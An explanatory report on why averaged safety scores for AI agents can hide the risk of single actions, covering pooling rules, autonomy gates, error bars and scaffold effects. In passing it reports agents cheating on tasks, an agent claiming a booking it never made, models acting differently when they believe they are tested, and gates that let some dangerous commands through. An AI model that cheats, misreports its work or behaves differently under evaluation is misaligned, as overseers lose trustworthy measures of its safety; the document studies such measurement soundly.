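# When average safety scores misstate the risk of single cases in AI agent evaluation and gating

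## Safety scores, gates and what they average over

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to finish a task a person has set. It runs commands, edits files, queries databases and sends messages, often over many steps. Developers, customers and government institutes want to know how often an agent does harm, and they usually answer with an aggregate score, which is one number for many cases, such as the share of test runs that contained a violation. An instance is the single case a decision is about, which may be an action, a file, a transcript or an attempt at a task. Aggregate scores help people choose between agents, decide whether to release one, and decide which actions it may take without asking anyone.

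A safety score averages over many runs, so it can misstate the risk of a single one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, lists how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent would get that score if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. Someone giving an agent work that resembles one of those two scenarios would need to know which pattern it follows.

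### Levels of counting

Usage varies, but *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers workable definitions. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt is a trial, and the full record of a trial, including every tool call and result, is a transcript. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end, which may differ from what the agent reports in the transcript. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The levels are listed below, with the units of software work added.

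| Level | One unit | What it groups |
|---|---|---|
| Step or action | one tool call, such as a shell command | nothing smaller |
| File | one source file as the agent leaves it | the edits to that file |
| Pull request | one set of changes proposed for a codebase | the files it changes |
| Transcript | the record of one attempt | the actions in that attempt |
| Task | one test with fixed inputs | repeated attempts |
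| Scenario | one setting, with its tools and starting state | the tasks in that setting |
| Benchmark | one collection of tests | tasks or scenarios |
| Model | one model inside one scaffold | its results on all benchmarks |

The rungs of this ladder don't nest neatly, because a single attempt can touch forty files and several attempts can edit the same file. Scores per file and scores per transcript therefore group the same work differently. The top rung also needs care. A scaffold is the software around a model that splits up work, calls tools and combines answers, and Anthropic points out that any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together, even when the results table lists only the model.

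Combining results from one level into a score for the next requires a rule, and evaluators choose different rules. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a transcript as unsafe if at least one executed action violates a safety criterion, and excludes actions that the agent proposed but did not carry out. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) has formulas for human interventions both per run and per step. If a supervisor steps in once during a 200-step run, the run needed help even though 199 of its steps did not. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which covers tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, measures both the share of runs that were completely unsafe and the share of safety criteria that the agent met in those same tests. An agent that met four out of five criteria in every run would score 80% on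 criteria and have no completely unsafe runs, although none of its runs would be fully safe.

Sometimes the available records limit which unit researchers can average over. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from the company's public interface because they could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. They acknowledge that deployments that make many calls in a row, such as software projects with repeated file edits, weigh more in the sample than deployments that finish in a few.

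### From failure probabilities to a pooled rate

Any score depends on the failure probability of each instance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats each attempt at a task as a draw with a fixed but unknown probability of success, ρ, so the failure probability is 1 − ρ. An evaluator estimates the failure probability by running the task N times and dividing the number of failures by N. The estimate is specific to that task and agent, since another agent may find the same task easier, and it also depends on the grader. An agent that never fails in N attempts may still have a failure probability above zero.

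Now sort the instances into strata, meaning groups that share a property such as task type or tool. The pooled rate, computed with the strata ignored, is a weighted sum of the rates within them:

P = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

Here r is the failure rate in a stratum and w is that stratum's share of all instances, so the weights add to 1. The rates depend on the agent, while the weights depend on the mix of work it is given. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the same sum with successes. Their agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest. Its overall score is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, though neither task has a success rate near 35%. Swapping the two shares raises the score to 0.65 with no change in the agent.

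An average safety score can be misleading when a small group of actions has a high failure rate. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,900 are routine and fail 0.1% of the time, and 100 change a production system, the live system that customers use, and fail 20% of the time. The expected number of failures is 9.9 + 20 = 29.9, or 0.299% of all actions. The agent's overall safety score is therefore 99.7%, even though one in five production changes fails and these changes, only 1% of the actions, account for two thirds of the failures. The score is also a poor guide to what to fix, because it would rise to 99.8% whether the developer eliminated every routine failure or halved the failure rate of production changes.

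The figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of tool calls, and about 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The researchers call their headline numbers reassuring and add that "these averages can obscure deployments at the frontier", where risk and autonomy are both high.

### Ways to combine cases

Averaging over instances is only one way to combine many cases into one number. The common rules for doing so give very different results on the 10,000 actions.

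| Rule | Failure score |
|---|---|
| Mean over instances (the pooled rate) | 0.3% |
| Mean over the two groups | 10.05% |
| Weighted mean, each production change counting 50 times | 6.8% |
| Maximum over the groups | 20% |
| Quantile: 95th percentile of failure probability | 0.1% |
| Quantile: 99.5th percentile of failure probability | 20% |
| Count | about 30 expected failures |

Each of these figures is calculated correctly. A mean over groups weights a hundred production changes as heavily as 9,900 routine actions, which is sensible if the next user's work may be of either kind but misleading if it will resemble the test mix. A quantile reflects the dangerous group only if it is set high enough, here above the 99th percentile. A count grows with use, so it is suitable for measuring total harm but makes a heavily used agent look less safe.

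In evaluation software, a single argument in a line of code can determine how scores are averaged. *Scoring Metrics*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its tool Inspect, describes a function that computes a metric for each group and then an overall figure. By default the overall figure covers all samples together. Another setting makes it the mean of the group values, which would lower the score of the agent above from 99.7% safe to just under 90%. The software also offers a median, a maximum, a test for at least k correct attempts, and pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. For an agent that succeeds three times in four, the probability of three successes in a row is only 42%. If 1 stands for a correct answer, the maximum keeps the best attempt, so a safety evaluator who wants the worst must score failures as 1 instead.

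Weights can also combine different qualities of a single case into one score. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, scores each task as a weighted sum of outcome safety, awareness of security risks and usefulness, with weights that add up to 1. When the danger comes from the agent's own way of working rather than an outside attack, only outcome safety counts. On the other tasks, usefulness can offset some of the points lost to an unsafe outcome, even before scores are averaged over tasks.

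### Gates and three kinds of decision

A gate is a rule that turns a score into a decision to allow, block or send to a human, and an autonomy gate determines what an agent may do without human approval. A gate can be a minimum benchmark average for release or a check on a single command. *AgentTrust* (2026) formally defines the second kind as a function that takes the proposed action and the history before it, and returns a verdict, a risk level from none to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation. The verdict is allow, warn, block or review. The action runs if the verdict is allow or warn, and review passes it to a human or a further policy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement that applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends whatever remains to a human. Designers of such a gate sort actions by whether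 they can be undone and how much damage they could do.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a widely used autonomy gate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks each tool call and aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In a study, 1,053 paid testers approved actions by hand, and each saw one plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The other 11% are false allows, harmful instances that a gate lets through. This is a share of dangerous commands only, so the harm in practice also depends on how often the agent proposes them. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Among sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user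 had not explicitly asked for, against 6.3% of those with manual approval. None of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. These results all favour the classifier over the average user, but the figures cannot be converted into one another, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

The usefulness of an aggregate score depends on the decision it is used for. To compare two agents, evaluators need accurate error bars and the same mix of work for both agents, since P changes with the weights. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly only on the benchmark. Repeated attempts at the same tasks do little to reduce uncertainty about the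 wider population. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the mean was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025, which overstated the precision. Even a well-measured average gain can include losses on some tasks. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training, its mean pass rate on banking-support tasks rose from 0.479 to 0.624, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though some of those falls were no doubt due to chance.

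A decision to release an agent covers every action it will later take, so the number of actions matters. At a pooled rate of 0.3%, a million actions produce 3,000 failures, about 2,000 of them in production if the mix of actions stays the same. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, recommends measures over whole transcripts for release in high-risk fields, because harm there is usually tied to a complete episode, such as a finished workflow. It reserves step-level measures for debugging and for rules that must hold at every step, such as never leaking secrets, and advises evaluators to report both kinds of measure.

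Deciding whether to allow one action calls for its instance-level risk, which is the probability of harm in that instance given what is known about it. If all we know is that the example agent has proposed an action, that probability is 0.3%, but if we can also see that the action changes a production system, it is 20%. Both figures are correct, but there is no good reason for a gate that can read the command to use the lower one. The 20% is also an average over a hundred changes, some of which may be nearly harmless and others nearly certain to fail.

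### Three views and four questions

Three results from statistics bear on how far we can reason from groups to cases. The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between group averages. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces this error to a 1950 article by the sociologist William S. Robinson. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison that holds in every stratum reverses in the pooled data. The modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP) is that a statistic depends on the size and boundaries of the units used to group the data.

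There are broadly three views on what evaluators should do. One is to decide on averages, because comparison and release concern harm over many uses, and single cases are too noisy to steer by. Another is to report each group separately and let no pooled figure stand alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) leans this way with its advice to treat each combination of model, prompt and scaffold as the thing under test. On the remaining view, a gate should judge each action or file on its own evidence, whatever the agent's record. One developer can hold all three for different decisions, but they pull apart on four questions:

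- Does a pattern across groups hold for single cases? If it does, a good average for a class of files or actions is a reason to trust a member of that class.
- Can pooling reverse a comparison? If it can, a buyer who goes by the overall score may pick the agent that is worse at every kind of work.
- How much does the score depend on the unit counted? A pass mark means little if a switch from actions to transcripts moves the same agent across it.
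- Do averages lose rare and severe failures? Those who decide on averages must show that the failures which matter most still register in the number they use.

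## The case for deciding on averages

Those who favour averages start from the fact that a release covers every later use of an agent. The total harm from a release equals the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use, so a developer that wants to keep the total low needs to know the average. On this view, the worst case and the typical case matter only for what they add to that total.

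### Expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out the calculation for misuse, where people try to do harm with a model's help. For each pathway of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the expected harm per success, in a unit chosen beforehand. To find the harm that AI adds, an analyst subtracts the harm attackers would have caused without it for each pathway, then adds up the differences.

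Suppose attackers attempt 100,000 small frauds a year, of which 1% succeed at a cost of $200 each, and 50 extortions, of which 2% succeed at a cost of $1 million each. The expected annual harm is $200,000 from fraud and $1 million from extortion. If the same people would have done $900,000 of damage without AI, the model adds $300,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* then multiplies the added harm by a factor that depends on the form of release. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. With invented factors of 0.2 for restricted access and 3 for open weights, the added harm would be $60,000 or $900,000, and the developer could compare all three options in dollars.

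The example also shows that an average can account for rare disasters, which critics often say averages ignore. One expected extortion a year outweighs a thousand frauds because the formula multiplies each success by the harm it causes. The plain success rate, about 1% of all attempts, does not reflect this difference in severity. The expected-harm argument therefore supports a severity-weighted mean much more than it supports the unweighted failure rates that evaluators usually publish.

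The same reasoning applies to accidents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates a safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the expected severity of the violation, then subtracting the product from 1. An agent that violates constraints in 2% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.99, as does one that violates them in 1% of tasks with a severity of 1. Anyone who decides on expected harm must treat these two agents as equally safe.

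### Noise in single verdicts

A single run is weak evidence about an agent because it either contains a failure or doesn't. An agent that fails 10% of the time will get through ten runs without a failure about 35% of the time. Ten clean runs rule out only failure probabilities above 26%, at 95% confidence. Over a thousand independent runs, the standard error of a 10% failure rate is just under one percentage point. Averaging also tends to cancel grading errors, so a grader that often misjudges single transcripts may still rank agents well.

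Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of 507 tasks before and after training, across five business scenarios, shows that a mean change can be much clearer than the changes on individual tasks. The observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of the 417 changes were large enough for a 95% interval to exclude zero, so for most tasks nobody could say with confidence whether training had helped. But the mean gain was clear in all five scenarios, at roughly 5 to 12 times its standard error.

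### More tasks or more repeats

Averaging removes noise only if the evaluator averages over the right things. Milletarì and Kundu divide an evaluation into three layers: scenarios, the tasks within each scenario (which they call "instances"), and the attempts at each task (samples). They treat the tasks in a test as independent draws from a large population of tasks the agent might face.

The success probability ρ varies from task to task with variance τ². If an evaluator runs one task N times, the observed pass rate scatters around ρ with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N. The mean over M tasks inherits both kinds of variation, and since the tasks are independent, M divides both:

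Var(mean pass rate) = (τ² + σ²/N) / M

Here σ² is the average of ρ(1 − ρ) over the population of tasks. N divides only σ², because repeating a task already in the test gives no information about tasks outside it.

An evaluation might have 50 tasks, with a between-task variance τ² of 0.04 and a within-task variance σ² of 0.1, which would fit an agent with a mean pass rate of about 83%. With ten attempts per task, the variance of the average score is (0.04 + 0.01)/50 = 0.001, so the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. With unlimited attempts, the variance is 0.04/50 = 0.0008, and the standard error is still 2.8 points. The table compares this with other ways to use the effort.

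| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.2 |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.7 |

Running 500 tasks once each gives a standard error about half that of running 50 tasks ten times each. In practice, writing a new task takes far more work than rerunning an old one, so some repetition makes sense. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how much repetition helps when questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the mean by a third and four cut it by half, but further answers can never bring the reduction above two thirds. The paper advises adding no more answers once the noise within questions is small compared with the variation between them.

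Comparisons between two agents can be more precise than either agent's own score. If both attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their scores task by task and average the differences. Hard tasks tend to lower both agents' scores, so subtracting removes much of the variation due to difficulty. By Miller's formula for paired differences, pairing halves the variance of the difference when scores are evenly spread and the two agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5.

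The variance formula also applies with scenarios in place of tasks, but averages are less reliable at that level. Before the extra training, the model's mean pass rates in the five scenarios ranged from 45.7% to 64.0%, with an overall mean of 51.8%. The standard error of the overall mean is about 1.5 points for a customer who cares only about those five kinds of business, but about 3.3 points for a developer who wants to generalise to business work at large, because the developer has only five scenarios to generalise from. Rerunning the tasks would barely reduce the larger error, and adding a sixth scenario would help more.

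### One number fixed in advance

Suppose an evaluator splits results into 20 groups and tests each for a difference at the usual 5% level. If the groups are independent and nothing has really changed, the probability that at least one looks significantly different is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. In the retail scenario of the training comparison, 10 of 98 tasks showed a significant change. About five would have done so if training had changed nothing, so several of the ten could easily be false alarms.

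Separate results also let people argue for whichever model they already favour. Miller imagines a choice between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a coding test and 2.7 on multilingual mathematics. A supporter of Dreadnought could point out that it wins two of the three tests. A supporter of Galleon could reply that the coding test has only 164 questions and that, with suitable error bars, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. If the parties agree on one measure and one pass mark before testing, they can't choose the results that suit them afterwards.

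In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic's release practice. He writes that the company gathers a lot of data on dangerous capabilities and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold for biological risk. His criticism concerns capability tests rather than average failure rates, and a number fixed in advance need not be an average. Still, committing to one figure is much easier than specifying how dozens of group results will count.

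Evaluators who want results for each group can correct for multiple comparisons, most simply by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of groups. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real problems harder to detect. With 16 groups and 100 runs per agent in each, suppose the new agent fails 10% of the time in one group where the old agent failed 5% of the time. An ordinary test would detect the doubling about 27% of the time, and a corrected test only about 5% of the time. A test of the pooled rate would almost certainly detect a doubling in every group, but a doubling in just one group would raise the pooled rate by only 0.3 percentage points, well within its random variation.

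The multiple-comparisons objection therefore applies strongly to searching many small groups after the fact, but only weakly when an evaluator names one or two dangerous groups beforehand and tests each heavily.

### Average rates in system cards

A system card describes a model and its developer's safety tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the average rate of harmless responses to requests that the model should decline, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before each conversation, the rate was 94.67%, with a margin of 0.73 points. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 96.34%. Anthropic traced most of the gap to requests about illegal substances, where the model often refused the explicit request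 but then gave related practical details. It noted that its graders were deliberately strict and that the consumer app's system prompt raised the rate to 99.53%, and it released the model.

In this case, the average showed a decline and a breakdown by area explained it. Because the decline was already clear in the pooled figure, Anthropic had less reason to worry about a chance result than if it had searched all 112 combinations of area and language for a bad one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported another slightly lower harmless rate, again mainly because of illegal substances. It described a small drop on election-related tests as within the margin of error.

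OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on averages in a similar way. In a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success in resisting instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI tests harmful requests without its products' extra safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour meets the company's safety bar. The card also gives a worst-case rate over repeated attacks.

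Broader safety arguments also use expected harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of August, claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". It makes a similar claim about severe misalignment that is still unknown and appears only in certain contexts. No test set can measure the failure rate of a problem nobody has found, so the second claim depends far more on judgement than a refusal rate does.

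### When the test mix differs from deployment

A test average predicts harm in use only if the test cases resemble real use. OpenAI built its main set of challenging prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". These rates can help compare models on hard cases, but multiplying them by the number of daily conversations would not give a meaningful estimate of daily errors.

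Records of real incidents have the same weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, contains 487 records, of which 184 (38%) involve actual harm. These include 179 of the 202 incidents found in the wild and reported safety failures, but only 5 of the 285 security disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall 38% mostly reflects how many records of each kind the catalogue contains, so adding many research demonstrations would lower it without making any agent safer.

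Defenders of averages reply that evaluators can correct the mix of test cases. They can reweight each group's rate by its share of real use, or test on a sample of real work, as OpenAI did with its Codex tasks. That sample came from OpenAI's own staff, so it represents the company's internal use better than its customers' use. Reweighting also assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests as in real use.

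That assumption is in some doubt. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, an examination of the model's internal states linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. If it does change behaviour, the failure rates within each group are wrong, and reweighting the groups cannot correct them. Evaluators would need to measure the rates with and without the awareness, or monitor the agent in real use.

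### When harms do not add up

The expected-harm argument lets many small harms balance one large one. That is reasonable for refunds or wasted hours, but much less so for a deleted archive with no backup. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts from the familiar formula for expected harm, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how widely people feel the harm. It then separates reversible from irreversible harm and argues that neither human review nor the ability to undo actions can substitute for preventing irreversible harm. Prevention here means removing the agent's ability to do the damage, and good results elsewhere don't compensate for leaving that ability in place.

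One reply is to keep the average but change what goes into it. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test of agents that configure computer networks, records whether the agent damaged any existing service in each run. Its main safety figure is the share of runs with no damage. If an agent sets up the new service correctly but breaks an old one, the run is labelled a "dangerous success". The safety figure is still a mean over runs, but useful work cannot offset damage within a run.

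Deciding on averages can require a great deal of testing. *ANI-Gamut* sets the standard for deployment at about a 1 in 100,000 probability of damage and judges that no current system comes close. To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets this standard, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent runs without any damage. Where testing on that scale is impractical, deployment decisions have to rely on limits on what the agent can do rather than on averages. Anthropic's risk report makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall reliability average because violations are "a tail phenomenon".

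### When errors cluster

Expected values add up whether or not the failures are connected. If one bug causes a hundred failures, they count as a hundred in the mean. The error bar, however, usually assumes that each case is a separate piece of evidence, and it is too narrow when cases share a cause. Miller recommends a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

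The sum includes every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, and s̄ is the mean score of all n questions. A cluster might be a set of questions about the same passage of text. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the sum is near zero. If the scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

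Using Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on a test that repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. A ratio of 3.05 means that 9,000 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for comparing models, argues that the statistical methods were already available but evaluators lacked a standard tool for applying them.

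In the main group of cases in *The Agent Incident Registry*, 24% involved actual harm, with a 95% interval of 20% to 29%. Because incident records cluster by source, the interval widened to between 15% and 38% when whole sources were resampled instead of single records.

The same problem can determine whether a difference between models is statistically significant. For the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 release, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each on every model. Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of runs and Opus 5 in 83.6%. If each model's 610 runs were independent, the 6.7-point gap would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence. If a model always responded to the same request in the same way, there would be only 61 observations per model and the gap would be about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The true figure is probably somewhere in between,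 and comparing the models request by request would narrow the uncertainty. Adding another hundred requests would also help a great deal, but running each existing request an eleventh time would add little.

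## The case for reporting each group separately

If evaluators publish each group's failure rate, buyers can weight the rates to match their own mix of work. Supporters of separate reporting add that groups often differ so widely, sometimes in opposite directions, that the pooled rate describes none of them.

Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in a 2023 *Science* article, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, that aggregate metrics hide where a system fails. They asked researchers to break results down by the features of a problem that affect performance, and to publish the result of every test case so that others could group the cases differently.

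### Effects that cancel out

Much of the recent evidence comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* by David Gringras of Harvard University. Its October 2026 version analyses 60,112 scored answers from six leading models, as they stood in February 2026, on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The third benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

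Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and calling simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises a draft answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the results.

Gringras committed in advance to treating differences within 2 percentage points as too small to matter. With all models and benchmarks pooled, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold therefore counted as equivalent to direct use, while map-reduce lowered the safe share by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The table below gives the change from direct use for each benchmark. The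 benchmark rows include only questions with a usable answer in both conditions, while the last row includes all answers.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

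The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless in the last row because its loss on bias and its gains elsewhere nearly cancel. Only four of the twelve separate comparisons fall reliably within the 2-point margin. The pooled figure also depends on how many questions each benchmark contains. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would reduce the measured map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.2.

The models differed even more than the benchmarks. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce barely changed the pooled share of independent answers, which went from 33.8% to 34.2%. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models moved by between −4.2 and +3.3 points. The pooled change of 0.4 points is therefore almost no help to anyone choosing a scaffold for Opus or Llama 4.

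One possible cause is that the models carried the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for about half of the items, and Llama 4 for about a quarter. When Opus did this, 18.7% of its final answers were independent, compared with 46.0% when it did not. For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. This pattern does not establish the cause, because Gringras found it after the fact and the questions that lead a model to repeat the user's opinions may differ in other ways.

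Part of the map-reduce loss on the other benchmarks comes from the test format, because the scaffold usually drops the multiple-choice options from the sub-questions. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Answer format also matters when the scaffold stays the same. In a separate experiment on 70 sycophancy questions, 33.7% of multiple-choice answers were independent, compared with 53.3% of open-ended ones, and the top model changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus. The two formats had different graders, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a safety rate labelled only with the model and the benchmark omits conditions that can change it by 20 points.

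These tests are question-and-answer tasks, and the ReAct scaffold had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt. The effect sizes may therefore not carry over to agents that edit files or run commands. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus from the results leaves a pooled map-reduce loss of 5.6 points, and scaffold effects still differ clearly between models.

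### Reliability of a composite score

A developer could average all four benchmarks and all four ways of using a model into one composite safety score. To see how well such a score separates models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* calculates a generalizability coefficient, a measure that psychologists developed for exams and rating scales. The idea is to imagine testing the same models again with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind. The coefficient is the share of the variance in composite scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

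G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵦ/nᵦ + σ²ₘₛ/nₛ + σ²ₘᵦₛ/(nᵦnₛ))

σ²ₘ is the variance of the models' true average scores. The next two terms measure how much the models' relative standing shifts from one benchmark to another and from one scaffold to another, each divided by the number tested. The last covers shifts specific to one combination of benchmark and scaffold, together with leftover noise. If G is 1, a new set of tests would put the models in the same order with the same gaps. If G is 0, the gaps come entirely from which tests the evaluator happened to pick.

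The estimate of G is 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance in composite scores reflects the models themselves. The paper puts the variance of the models' true averages (σ²ₘ) at roughly 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The error in each model's composite score must then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a five-point lead could easily come from the choice of tests. Most of this error arises because different models do well on different benchmarks. Adding benchmarks would therefore help, and Gringras projects a G of 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds.

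The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, mainly because only five models had complete data. The estimate also changes with the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 under a method that can include the sixth model, and 0 on the data before exclusions. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on this composite. That is reasonable, since the interval includes values from useless to very good, but such a wide interval doesn't prove that composites are unreliable. A study with thirty models could determine whether they are.

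The calculation of G assumes that the four benchmarks are a sample from a larger population, so a buyer who cares about exactly these four properties has less to worry about. G also concerns how models compare with one another, whereas a release decision usually compares one model with a fixed pass mark, so the difficulty of the chosen benchmarks matters as well. Generalizability theory has a second coefficient for such decisions, dependability, which can't be higher than G. Here it would probably be much lower, since the benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 1.5% for the model and 0.5% for the scaffold.

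The paper proposes replacing the composite with a scorecard that has one row per safety property and one column per configuration. Where a scaffold lowers safety, the scorecard also gives a "number needed to harm", a measure borrowed from medicine. Here it is the average number of questions it takes to produce one extra unsafe answer. For map-reduce, the number is 14 in the pooled data and 5 on TruthfulQA.

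### Finding the broken part

Separate scores can also help developers find faults. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, describe tests for an agent that takes food and drink orders. They divide its scaffold into layers, such as safety checks or the rules for escalating a request, and give each layer its own tests. The tests never call a language model, so they always give the same result, and 225 of them run in 2.4 seconds. The developers compare every software change with a locked baseline of 238 passing tests and block the change if any group's pass rate falls.

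To check the method, they broke seven layers one at a time. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and group sizes they report.

| Broken layer | Own tests failed | Fall in own pass rate (points) | Fall in overall pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting out-of-scope requests | 4 of 11 | 36 | 1.7 |
| Reading the user's intent | 5 of 20 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Escalation | 8 of 16 | 50 | 4.6 |
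| Defence scan | 12 of 19 | 63 | 5.0 |
| Rewriting requests | 12 of 15 | 80 | 5.9 |
| Splitting orders into sub-goals | 10 of 11 | 91 | 5.9 |
| Matching words to catalogue items | 20 of 21 | 95 | 26.5 |

In the first row, the overall rate moves so little because four failures are 36% of the group's 11 tests but 1.7% of all 238. The last fault is the exception because many other layers rely on the catalogue, and tests failed in nine groups. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment for a second client, Starbucks in Singapore, they wrote only 16 tests, and the overall pass rate fell by 6 to 38 percentage points. A fault is harder to see in the average when a smaller share of the tests covers it.

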